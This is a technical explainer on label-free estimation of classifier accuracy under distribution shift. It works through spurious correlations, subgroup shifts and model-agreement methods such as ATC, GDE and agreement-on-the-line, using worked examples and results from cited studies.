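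What the simple version leaves out is that real examples vary in how clearly they show the true feature. A large group of examples will probably include some very unclear ones, while a small group may not. Suppose the size of the true feature varies between 0.2 and 2.2. Among the many training examples with a matching background, the least clear one has size 0.2. Among the few counterexamples (cows on sand and camels on grass), the least clear one has size 1.0. Max-margin training looks for the smallest weights, $w$ on the true feature and $s$ on the background, that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

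$$0.2\,w + s \ge 1, \qquad 1.0\,w - s \ge 1.$$

A classifier that ignores the background needs $w = 5$. One that uses the background needs only $w = 1.67$ and $s = 0.67$. Training produces the second classifier because its weight vector is shorter, with length 1.8. It classifies every training example correctly, but it will misclassify any new counterexample whose true feature is smaller than 0.4.

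Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $\rho$ be the length of the shortest weight vector that separates the counterexamples using only the true features, divided by the length of the one that separates all the data in this way. For a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$, they prove that its weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho}\ \le\ w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 .$$

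In the example, $\rho$ is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. With only two features, the effect fades quickly as counterexamples accumulate, because one of the counterexamples will soon be unclear too. On a high-dimensional representation of images of handwritten digits, however, the required length kept growing with the number of training examples, so fitting a small group still required a much smaller length than fitting the whole dataset.

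Gradient descent adds a statistical skew. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps move each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. For a background that matches 90% of the time, that average is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Later steps could undo this, but the gradients shrink as the classifier fits the data. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, even in datasets with no geometric skew, the background's share of the score falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving the share therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

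They isolated this effect by making two copies of a set of images, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed, then duplicating the matching images until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the nearest examples lie, so there was still no geometric skew. Yet networks trained on the unequal data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on equal data, for both digits and small photographs.

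Looking for obvious correlations with the label won't always reveal the problem. In one of their experiments, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few green, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. When they tinted all the test images green, accuracy still fell by 20% or more. They traced this to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not see.

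In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers also relied almost exclusively on the confounding feature when it was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity. They often overfitted to the counterexamples in the training set, classifying all of them correctly but doing badly on new ones. Accuracy on the training counterexamples therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned the true feature.

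These mistakes can also be confident. When counterexamples are very rare, the weight on the spurious feature approaches 1. Reversing the feature then changes the score by about 2, so an example that scored $+1$ on the correct side now scores about $-1$. The example is now misclassified but about as far from the boundary as before, so the classifier's confidence is about the same.

### The two-feature model

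Garg and colleagues used a version of this task to study ATC. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The true feature is $x = yu$, where its size $u$ is uniform on $[0.2, 2.2]$. The spurious feature $b$ equals $y$ in 90% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs, and otherwise equals $-y$. The classifier gives both features a weight of 1 and predicts the sign of $x + b$. (These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

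Multiplying the score by the label shows when the classifier is right:

$$y(x+b) = \begin{cases} u + 1 & \text{if the features match},\\ u - 1 & \text{if they conflict.}\end{cases}$$

It is always right when the features match, and wrong when they conflict and $u < 1$. That covers the part of the range from 0.2 to 1, or 40% of conflicting inputs. Hence

$$A_S = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 96\%, \qquad A_T = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 64\%.$$

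ATC estimates the target accuracy exactly. Confidence rises with the absolute score $|x+b|$, so we can apply the threshold $t$ to that score. Matching inputs all have absolute scores of at least 1.2. Conflicting inputs have absolute score $|u-1|$, which is below $t$ for a fraction $t$ of them when $t \le 0.8$. ATC sets $t$ so that the fraction of source inputs below it equals the source error of 4%, which gives $0.1\,t = 0.04$ and $t = 0.4$. On the target, $0.9 \times 0.4 = 36\%$ of inputs fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates 64% accuracy.

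The disagreement estimate does badly when both classifiers have learned the same shortcut, because they make nearly all the same mistakes. Suppose a second classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of 1.1 instead of 1. It makes every mistake that the first one makes, and also misclassifies conflicting inputs with $u$ between 1 and 1.1, which are 5% of conflicting inputs. The two therefore disagree on $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$ of target inputs, so GDE estimates an accuracy of 95.5%, which is 31.5 points too high.

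AC depends on the scale of the weights, which has no effect on accuracy. If we multiply both weights by the same constant greater than 1, every prediction stays the same, but the confidence $1/(1+e^{-|\text{score}|})$ rises. ATC doesn't change, because its threshold scales with the scores.

| Both weights | AC | DoC | ATC | True accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65.0% | 74.9% | 64% | 64% |
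| 2.2 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 90.5% | 64% | 64% |
| increasing without limit | 100% | 96% | 64% | 64% |

AC is nearly right in the first row only because the classifier's underconfidence on the source happens to offset its overconfidence on the target. Its mean confidence on the source is 86.2%, while its accuracy there is 96%. In the second row, mean confidence on the source equals source accuracy, as a developer might arrange with temperature scaling, and both AC and DoC are 12 points too high. With very large weights, DoC returns the source accuracy.

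Garg and colleagues simulated the model over a range of target correlations and again found that ATC matched the true accuracy throughout, while AC, DoC and GDE did not.

### What ATC's success depends on

ATC is accurate when wrong answers above the threshold are as common as right answers below it. In this model, the wrong answers above the threshold are conflicting inputs with $u$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the right answers below it are conflicting inputs with $u$ between 1 and 1.4. Each group makes up 20% of conflicting inputs, which is 2% of all inputs on the source and 18% on the target. The two groups are still equal after the shift, so their errors cancel. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC stays accurate in this model for every target correlation and any pair of weights, as long as the weight on the true feature is positive.

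But the proof requires the true feature to keep the same distribution within each class. The next table shows results when the true feature's range changes in the target. The features still conflict in 90% of inputs, and the threshold is still 0.4.

| Size of true feature in target | Confident mistakes | Unconfident successes | True accuracy | ATC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 to 2.2 | 18% | 18% | 64% | 64% |
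| 0.2 to 1.5 | 27.7% | 27.7% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 36% | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 0.6 to 2.6 | 0% | 18% | 82% | 64% |

If the true feature weakens to between 0.2 and 1.2, the classifier is wrong on 80% of conflicting inputs, and its accuracy is 28%. ATC estimates 46%, 18 points too high. The weakening concentrates inputs at the low end, where the classifier makes confident mistakes, and removes half of the range where it had been correct but unconfident. If the true feature becomes clearer instead, ATC can be 18 points too low. In this example, the overestimate begins only when the top of the range falls below 1.4. Garg and colleagues attribute the overestimate to shrinking the range, but a moderate reduction does no harm, as the second row shows.

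In general, ATC's estimate stays accurate only if the ratio of confident mistakes to unconfident successes stays fixed. ATC sets that ratio to one on the source data, and the unlabelled target data can't show whether it has changed. The true feature could easily weaken at the same time as the spurious correlation breaks. For example, patients without a drain may well be at an earlier stage of the disease, with less to see in the lung itself.

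ATC also needs counterexamples in the source, meaning inputs whose features conflict. A validation set of 1,000 inputs contains only about 100 of them, and they alone determine the threshold. The error bound that Garg and colleagues prove shrinks as the number of counterexamples grows, so even a huge validation set helps little if it contains very few. If the spurious feature always matched the label in the source, this classifier would have 100% source accuracy, and any threshold between 0 and 1.2 would fit. On the target, those thresholds give accuracy estimates ranging from 100% down to 10%.

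The model also favors ATC because conflict between the features lowers the classifier's confidence. All of the classifier's mistakes have absolute scores below 0.8, while every matching input has an absolute score of at least 1.2. On both source and target, half of the predictions with absolute scores below 0.8 are right, and all of those above 0.8 are right. If we replaced the classifier's stated confidence with these two accuracies, AC would also give 64%, since 72% of target inputs have absolute scores below 0.8. AC therefore fails here because the confidence curve has the wrong shape. Garg and colleagues found something similar with importance re-weighting, which weights source results by how common each confidence level is on the target. It recovered the true accuracy when they divided the confidence scale into bins of equal width, but not when they used 100 bins containing equal numbers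 of inputs.

No such correction could help the drain-only classifier, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Real networks presumably fall between these two cases.

### Tests on images and text

Few studies test these estimates on data with a controlled spurious feature. Datasets such as Waterbirds (land and water birds against land and water backgrounds) and CelebA (faces of celebrities) are standard for testing training methods, but studies of label-free estimates have mostly used corruptions, new styles and new locations. Even a test on CelebA may not involve a spurious feature. For example, *Mandoline* (2021) estimated the accuracy of classifiers that distinguish men from women when the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. The blur made the task harder, and one network's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%, but no feature that had predicted the label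 stopped predicting it.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They added an artefact to chest X-rays so that it correlated with the diagnosis in training, then varied the share of minority images, in which that correlation did not hold. AC, DoC, ATC and their own variants all overestimated performance as that share grew and underestimated it as the share shrank. The paper reports these errors only in plots, so their direction is clearer than their size.

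This matches the drain-only classifier, where AC is too high when the correlation weakens and too low when it strengthens. The two-feature model instead predicts that ATC will be accurate in both directions. The planted artefact evidently upset the balance between confident mistakes and unconfident correct predictions. One experiment can't show how often this happens, but it makes the theorem a weak reason to trust ATC when a medical classifier may have learned a shortcut.

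Flühmann and colleagues also tested real shifts between three public collections of X-rays, where the methods estimated accuracy better than recall, the share of ill patients that the classifier identifies. The average error in estimated accuracy was 6.4 points for both AC and ATC and 6.8 for DoC. For recall, the errors were 12.4 points for AC, 16.0 for ATC and 14.6 for DoC. When most patients are healthy, a classifier can miss many of the ill ones with little effect on accuracy, so an accuracy estimate may look fine even if the classifier misses them because they have no drain.

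For text, the closest evidence comes from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in the *WILDS* collection. The task is to detect toxic comments, and a known risk is that classifiers treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. On comments grouped by the identities they mention, Garg and colleagues found average estimation errors of 11.0 points for both AC and DoC after temperature scaling, and 16.7 for GDE. These are absolute errors, and the groups also differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the shortcut.

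*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examined extremely confident predictions on Waterbirds, using heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each one. Correct predictions relied mainly on the bird, while wrong ones relied more on the background. Entropy, the score used in one version of ATC, could not separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones. If many mistakes are made with such high confidence, they will score above any threshold that ATC might choose.

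*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns the monitoring of risk decisions, warns that confidence-based estimates break when the relation between inputs and labels changes. They can also break without such a change, as in the two-feature model, where the sign of the true feature determines the label in both source and target. The shift in that model is a covariate shift, and the source contains all four combinations of label and spurious feature, so methods built for covariate shift could work in principle. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for binary classifiers on tabular data. It would still need inputs that record the true feature and enough counterexamples to learn from.

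### Repairs that require knowing the feature

A developer who knows which feature is spurious has better options. Kina and Petersen treat the whole problem as one of calibration. Ordinary training calibrates a classifier to the disease rate in each group, so it learns a high rate for patients with drains and a low one for patients without. If the classifier gives a patient in group $g$ a probability $r$ of being ill, and the disease rate in that group was $\pi_g$, they convert $r$ to the probability $r'$ that would apply at a common rate $\pi^*$. In terms of odds (the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy), the conversion is

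$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} .$$

For a patient with a drain in the drain-only example, both $r$ and $\pi_g$ are 0.75. With a common rate of 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.5, so AC would give the true accuracy of 50%. In Kina and Petersen's experiment, recalibrating each group in this way changed the AUROC from 0.995 and 0.226 to 0.73 in both groups, so the network had learned something about the lungs. They used the correction to repair the classifier and did not test accuracy estimates. To estimate accuracy with it, a hospital would need to know which patients have drains and how common the disease now is in each group.

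It may be possible to infer some of this from unlabelled data. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) did so for digits whose colour was correlated with their class in training. It applied expectation–maximisation to 64 or 512 unlabelled test images, alternating between estimating which group each image belonged to and updating the group proportions. The adapted classifier did at least as well as the alternatives at every level of correlation in the target data.

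Group proportions can be turned into an accuracy estimate by weighting each group's source accuracy by its share of the target. In the two-feature model this gives $0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 64\%$, which is correct. If the true feature weakens to between 0.2 and 1.2, the estimate stays at 64% but the accuracy falls to 28%. This 36-point overestimate is twice as large as ATC's, because ATC responds to the lower scores.

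Another option is to simulate the feared change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered images to look as though they came from a different scanner or from a patient of the other sex, and measured how much performance changed. On chest X-rays, the simulated performance changes had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best of the older methods. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation was better at separating large drops from small ones than at ranking similar drops. For the drain problem, someone would first have to suspect the drain, and could then add drains to labelled source images or remove them, although the study did not test this.

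### Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard

Spurious correlations also weaken out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that don't belong to any class the model knows and which developers might use when they don't know which feature is spurious. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They then tested the networks on land and water scenes without birds, and on unrelated pictures such as house numbers. The detector's threshold accepted 95% of ordinary bird images, and the table gives the share of out-of-distribution images it wrongly accepted.

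| Background matches bird in training | Scenes without birds accepted | Unrelated images accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The increase for unrelated images is more convincing than the one for scenes without birds, where results varied by about 12 points between training runs. With only four runs per setting, the rise from 60% to 74% could partly be noise. The detector's acceptance of these scenes is easier to explain, because the networks classified 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as water birds. In a similar test on CelebA, they classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair, since most of the grey-haired people in the training data were men.

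Detectors that use a network's internal features do much better on unrelated images than detectors that use its confidence. When backgrounds matched the label 70% of the time, a confidence-based detector accepted 47.5% of these images, while one based on distances between internal features accepted only 0.8%. But the feature-based detector still accepted 69.4% of the birdless scenes, compared with 74.7% for the confidence-based one.

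Even a perfect detector of foreign images would miss the shift in this section. A water bird photographed on land belongs to a class the network knows, so the detector should accept it. In the two-feature model, every target input could also have come from the source, and only the proportions differ. Comparing the full set of source scores with the full set of target scores would reveal the shift, because the share of absolute scores below 1.2 rises from 10% to 90%. With the drain-only classifier, even that comparison shows no change, so the hospital will learn that drains no longer indicate disease only if someone diagnoses a sample of the patients.

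## What happens when subgroups change in number or new ones appear?

If a classifier is overconfident on some subgroup, label-free estimates overstate its overall accuracy more as that subgroup's share of the data grows. Developers can easily miss the problem on the source data, where slight underconfidence on a large subgroup can offset strong overconfidence on a small one. The broken correlations in the previous section are one example, since cows on sand become more common relative to cows on grass. Subgroups can also differ in age, dialect, breed or anything else that makes some inputs harder to classify.

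Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, define two such shifts for an attribute $a$ with possible values $v$. Under low-data drift, a value is much rarer in training than in use. Under unseen data shift, a value that is absent from the source ($P_S(a=v)=0$) appears in the target ($P_T(a=v)>0$). They treat the second as an extreme case of the first, and assume in both that inputs with given attributes have the same distribution in source and target. The difference matters a lot for estimating accuracy, because only a rare subgroup, not an absent one, has labelled source examples.

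### Errors that cancel only at the source proportions

Suppose group A makes up 95% of the source and group B the other 5%.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 95% | 93% | −2 |
| Group B | 40% | 78% | +38 |
| Source (95% A, 5% B) | 92.25% | 92.25% | 0 |
| Target (50% A, 50% B) | 67.5% | 85.5% | +18 |

On the source, average confidence (AC) equals accuracy exactly. On a target with equal numbers from each group, AC overestimates accuracy by 18 points, even though the classifier behaves the same way on every member of A and B as it did before.

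In general, let $\pi_T(g)$ be the share of the target in group $g$, and let $b_g$ be the classifier's mean confidence in that group minus its accuracy there. Then

$$\hat A_{AC} - A_T = \sum_g \pi_T(g)\, b_g .$$

In the example, this equals $40w - 2$ points, where $w$ is group B's share of the target. It is zero only at $w = 5\%$, and AC rises by 4 points relative to the true accuracy for every 10 percentage points added to B's share.

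Only the averages match in this example, which is a weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level. But strict calibration doesn't help either. The classifier of sharp and blurred images in the first section was strictly calibrated on the source, yet had biases of −20 and +20 points in its two groups.

The formula also works for ATC if we replace mean confidence with the share of the group above the threshold, and for GDE if we replace it with the rate of agreement within the group. DoC subtracts the source bias, so if each group's bias stays the same, it overestimates accuracy by $\sum_g (\pi_T(g)-\pi_S(g))\,b_g$. ATC did so well in the two-feature model because its bias was zero both where the features matched and where they conflicted, so the proportions didn't affect its error.

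When the target consists of a single group, the overestimate is that group's bias. Garg and colleagues came close to this case in their CivilComments tests, where they sorted the comments into 18 target sets by the demographic identities mentioned. ATC's average error was 7.1 points, and the errors given earlier for the other estimates were between 11 and 17. These are absolute errors, so some of the biases behind them may be negative, but they suggest that group biases of 10 points are not unusual.

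### Confident mistakes in the worst-served groups

The best evidence on whether group B's 40% accuracy and 78% confidence are realistic comes from research on selective classification. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other inputs to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained networks on five datasets with known spurious features and divided each dataset into groups by label and spurious feature. One group was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device.

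Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour, accuracy in that group fell as the threshold rose.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the inputs. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

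Jones and colleagues explain this using margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong, where zero confidence means a 50% probability. The worst groups had disproportionately many large negative margins, which are confident mistakes.

ATC's bias, both within each group and overall, is the share of predictions that are wrong but above its threshold minus the share that are right but below it. Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and with means of 1.645 in group A and −0.25 in group B. The accuracies are then 95% and 40%, as before, and ATC sets its threshold at 0.32. In group A, 93% of predictions are above that threshold, compared with 75% in group B, so the biases are about −2 and +35 points. When the two groups are the same size, ATC estimates an accuracy of 84%, which is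 almost 17 points too high and hardly better than AC's estimate.

The same curves reproduce the CelebA result. If the classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds 1, its accuracy rises from 92% to 98% on the source but falls from 40% to 32% in group B. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and any other symmetric margin distribution where the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave to the left of the mean, raising the threshold increases accuracy if it started at 50% or higher and decreases it otherwise.

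They partly fixed this with group DRO, a training method that minimises the highest loss of any group. It made the groups' margins much more similar, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the worst groups too. They didn't test accuracy estimates, but the formula suggests that these should also improve. If every group has the same bias $b$, the overall bias is $b$ whatever the groups' proportions, and DoC removes it. But group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and it can equalise only the groups in the training data.

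### Reweighting by known groups

Group membership is often visible without labels, so a developer who knows the groups can weight each group's source accuracy by its share of the target, as in the previous section, instead of using confidence. In the example this gives $0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 40 = 67.5\%$, which is correct. The main drawback is noise, because a validation set of 1,000 inputs contains only 50 from group B. The accuracy measured on those 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, which adds about 3.5 points of error to an estimate for a target that is half B.

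*Mandoline* turns this idea into a general method. Users write slicing functions, which are simple rules that sort inputs into possibly overlapping groups. The method then weights each labelled source example by how common its combination of slices is in the target relative to the source. In a test on CivilComments, the researchers changed the proportions of comments mentioning eight identities. The unadjusted source accuracy was off by 1.6 points and the reweighted estimate by 0.12. Imprecise slices also worked, with rules such as looking for "male", "man" or "men" giving an error of 0.10 points.

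This was an easy test, since the accuracy had hardly moved. A weighting method that used no slices at all came within 0.03 points.

Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each slice stays the same, which may fail if the slice contains a mixture that changes. Let $g$ stand for the slices and $h$ for other relevant properties that the user has left out. The error bound in *Mandoline* then includes the following term, written here for discrete properties:

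$$\sum_g P_T(g) \sum_h \big|\,P_T(h \mid g) - P_S(h \mid g)\,\big| .$$

More data will not shrink this term. Only better slices will.

The paper's hardest test, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, shows how much the choice matters. The source was SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and the target was HANS, which contains only pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence doesn't follow in 1.7% of such pairs in SNLI and half of them in HANS, so a classifier that always answers "follows" when the words overlap would be right on 98% of these pairs in SNLI and 50% in HANS.

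| Slices used | Average error (points) |
|---|---:|
| Word overlap | 16.9 |
| + signs that the second sentence doesn't follow | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the classifier's entropy | 5.9 |
| + a network trained to tell source from target | 0.6 |

Word overlap was the obvious slice, but using it alone left an error of 17 points. The final improvement also depended on a favourable set-up, in which the researchers had moved 1% of HANS into the labelled source. The added network picked out exactly those examples, and without them the source would have had no labelled HANS pairs to give more weight to.

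Reweighting can also make an accuracy estimate worse if the groups only appear to have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts which users of a music service will cancel, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When they increased the share of inactive users, reweighting cut the error of the estimate from 0.12 to 0.01. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. Reweighting treated these users as inactive and raised the error from 0.09 to 0.16. With both changes at once, reweighting raised the error from 0.06 to 0.11. In all three cases the monitor shows more users with little or no activity, so an operator has to find out why before choosing to reweight.

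### Subgroups that the source does not contain

Reweighting cannot account for a group that has no source examples. *Mandoline* explicitly assumes that every combination of slices in the target also occurs in the source. Suppose the target is 50% group A, 20% group B and 30% a new group C, and the classifier is right 20% of the time on C and 61.5% of the time overall. Reweighting can use only A and B, so it rescales their shares to add up to one and estimates an accuracy of 79.3%, nearly 18 points too high. A broader slice could include both C and some familiar inputs, but using it assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both.

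Confidence can at least be measured on group C. If the classifier's mean confidence there is 80%, its bias is between −20 points (if it is always right) and +80 points (if it is always wrong). With C making up 30% of the target, this contributes between −6 and +24 points to AC's error, and the source has no labels from C to narrow that range.

Garg and colleagues tested this on the four BREEDS datasets, in which the network must predict broad classes made by grouping ImageNet classes. A network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. They did not pre-train the networks on the full ImageNet, which would have included the "new" subgroups. They applied the same kinds of corruption and natural shift to familiar and new subgroups, so comparing the two shows how much error the new subgroups add. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, after temperature scaling,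 with the entropy version of ATC.

| Dataset | AC, familiar | AC, new | GDE, familiar | GDE, new | ATC, familiar | ATC, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 12.9 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 9.9 | 23.5 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 29.6 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

Every error was larger on new subgroups. ATC was still the best of the three, but its estimates on Nonliving-26 were off by 18 points on average. Results were similar with a second network architecture. Garg and colleagues also tried importance re-weighting, which amounts to *Mandoline* with confidence as the only slice. Its errors on new subgroups were 27.0 points on Living-17 and 31.5 on Nonliving-26, no better than AC's.

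These are again absolute errors, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) ran similar tests and includes plots that do show this. It reports that AC and ATC "often severely underestimate the error", and so overestimate accuracy, most clearly on Nonliving-26. This is probably because a network assigns an unfamiliar breed to whichever broad class it most resembles, often with high confidence.

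Labelled data from other shifts helped only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted a line from DoC to true accuracy on corrupted and natural images of familiar subgroups, then used it on new ones. On Living-17, this reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without this fitting. On Nonliving-26, fitted DoC did slightly better than ATC, with an error of 18.1 points against 19.4. The fitted line carried over poorly on Living-17 because familiar and new subgroups fall along two separate lines in their plot, so the same DoC value corresponds to different accuracies.

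That result also limits what we can conclude from high correlations. *MANO* (2024), which introduced the matrix-norm score mentioned earlier, reports an $R^2$ above 0.96 under subpopulation shift. But the line used to convert the score into an accuracy may be wrong if the labelled data include only familiar subgroups.

Transport estimates look more promising. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* reports that a version of COT with a threshold was off by 5.5 points on the new subgroups of Living-17, compared with 9.5 for ATC, and by 10.5 points on those of Nonliving-26, compared with 16.6. Transport methods assume stable class proportions, and in these tests the broad classes presumably stayed about equally common while the subgroups within them changed. In real use, a new subgroup could easily change the class proportions too.

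### Estimating accuracy within each group

Another approach is to estimate each group's accuracy separately, so that the estimate doesn't rely on errors in different groups canceling out. Li and colleagues do this for classes, giving each predicted class its own temperature or threshold. Networks trained on unequal class sizes tend to mistake rare classes for common ones. They are therefore overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, and using a single temperature for all classes leaves both errors in place.

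Separate calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points across three tasks. For recall, which is accuracy within one true class, it reduced the error from 20.4 to 15.0 points. So even with separate calibration, the estimates were much less reliable for a single class than for the whole dataset.

The method helped surprisingly little in the earlier test with only the two rarest classes, where an error of more than 20 points remained. This is plausibly because it corrects confidence by predicted class. If the target contains only ships and trucks, every prediction of "aeroplane" is wrong, but the corrected confidence still reflects how often that prediction was right on validation data, which included aeroplanes.

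Other methods add a few labels. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) combined a small labelled sample with unlabelled data to estimate how much a classifier's accuracy differs between groups. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) used both kinds of data to estimate how likely each label is, given the classifiers' scores, then applied those probabilities to the scores within each group. On hospital records, estimates from the labelled data alone had errors 5.3 times as large as this method's for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times as large for race and 2.4 times as large for age.

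This is a large gain, but the second step assumes that a given score means the same thing in every group. That assumption fails in the example with groups A and B, where a method that pools the groups would tend to overestimate accuracy in B.

Labelling examples from the new group avoids the assumption. With 50 labelled examples from group C, the standard error of its accuracy would be at most about 7 points, which contributes at most about 2 points to the standard error of the overall estimate for a target that is 30% C. To collect those examples, someone first has to notice that group C exists, because a random sample of 50 target inputs would include only about 15 of its members.

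## When does agreement between models stop tracking accuracy?

Agreement between models stops tracking accuracy when the models make too many of the same mistakes. The disagreement estimate (GDE) counts every shared wrong answer as correct, so relying on agreement requires a reason to expect the models' mistakes to differ. The two main candidate reasons are that large collections of networks tend to be calibrated and that agreement and accuracy have followed the same line on many past shifts.

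### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues point out that on real data, disagreement exceeds error on many inputs, error exceeds disagreement on many others, and the differences roughly cancel. This contradicts an early explanation for GDE, which was that every input is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or so hard that each network guesses at random. The equality would then hold on every input, because two networks that guess at random disagree exactly as often as each one errs.

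Their own explanation is the calibration of the ensemble, and two classes are enough to show how the equality fails without it. Take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks predict class 0 and the rest predict class 1, and let $c$ be the fraction of these inputs that really belong to class 0. Calibration class by class means that $c = q$. Two random networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, and a random network is wrong with probability $c(1-q) + (1-c)q$, so

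$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-c)(2q-1).$$

Suppose 90% of the networks predict class 0 on each input in some group of target inputs, but only half of those inputs are class 0. Disagreement is 18% and error is 50%, so GDE overestimates accuracy by 32 points. If the networks had split evenly on each input, error and disagreement would both be 50% regardless of the labels. Miscalibration therefore biases GDE's estimate most where the networks nearly all agree.

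Kirsch and Gal, in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular, because anyone with the labels to check calibration on the target could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in their caveats. Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds even for two random answers drawn from the probabilities of a single calibrated network, so in theory GDE depends on much the same kind of assumption as average confidence.

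They then tested whether calibration holds under a shift, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a target dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was markedly worse on the target. As they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, calibration got worse on both datasets, but the gap between error and disagreement hardly grew. This may be because, in the two-class formula, the difference between $q$ and $c$ has no effect on the gap where the networks are evenly split, but the calibration measure still includes it in full.

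The theorem does not fully explain why disagreement tracks error so closely. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests on ordinary source data, networks with different starting weights had an error of 33.7% and a disagreement of 30.7%, a gap of 3 points. Given the measured calibration error, the theorem would have allowed a gap of up to 9.8 points. For an ensemble of two networks, the size people use in practice, it would have allowed about 45. GDE often works better than its theory guarantees, but users cannot tell from this when it will stop working.

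### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy. It builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that, on many shifts, models' target accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against their source accuracies. Fitting that line requires target labels, but Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, usually follows nearly the same line.

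Both lines are straighter after a probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

1. Collect several networks and compute how often each pair agrees on the source and on the target.
2. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a line to them, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
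3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the method gives no reason to trust the estimate.
4. Apply the line to each network's source accuracy:

$$\hat A = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + b\big).$$

This version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement of the particular networks in question. For networks $h$ and $h'$ with agreement rates $G_S$ and $G_T$, it sets

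$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\hat A) + \Phi^{-1}(\hat A')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G_T) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + \Phi^{-1}(A_S')}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G_S)\right).$$

Each pair gives one equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that fit all the equations best. This takes at least three networks.

On foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, for example, the agreement line had slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. For a network with 95% source accuracy, ALine-S estimates 88.3% accuracy on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is about one point too high.

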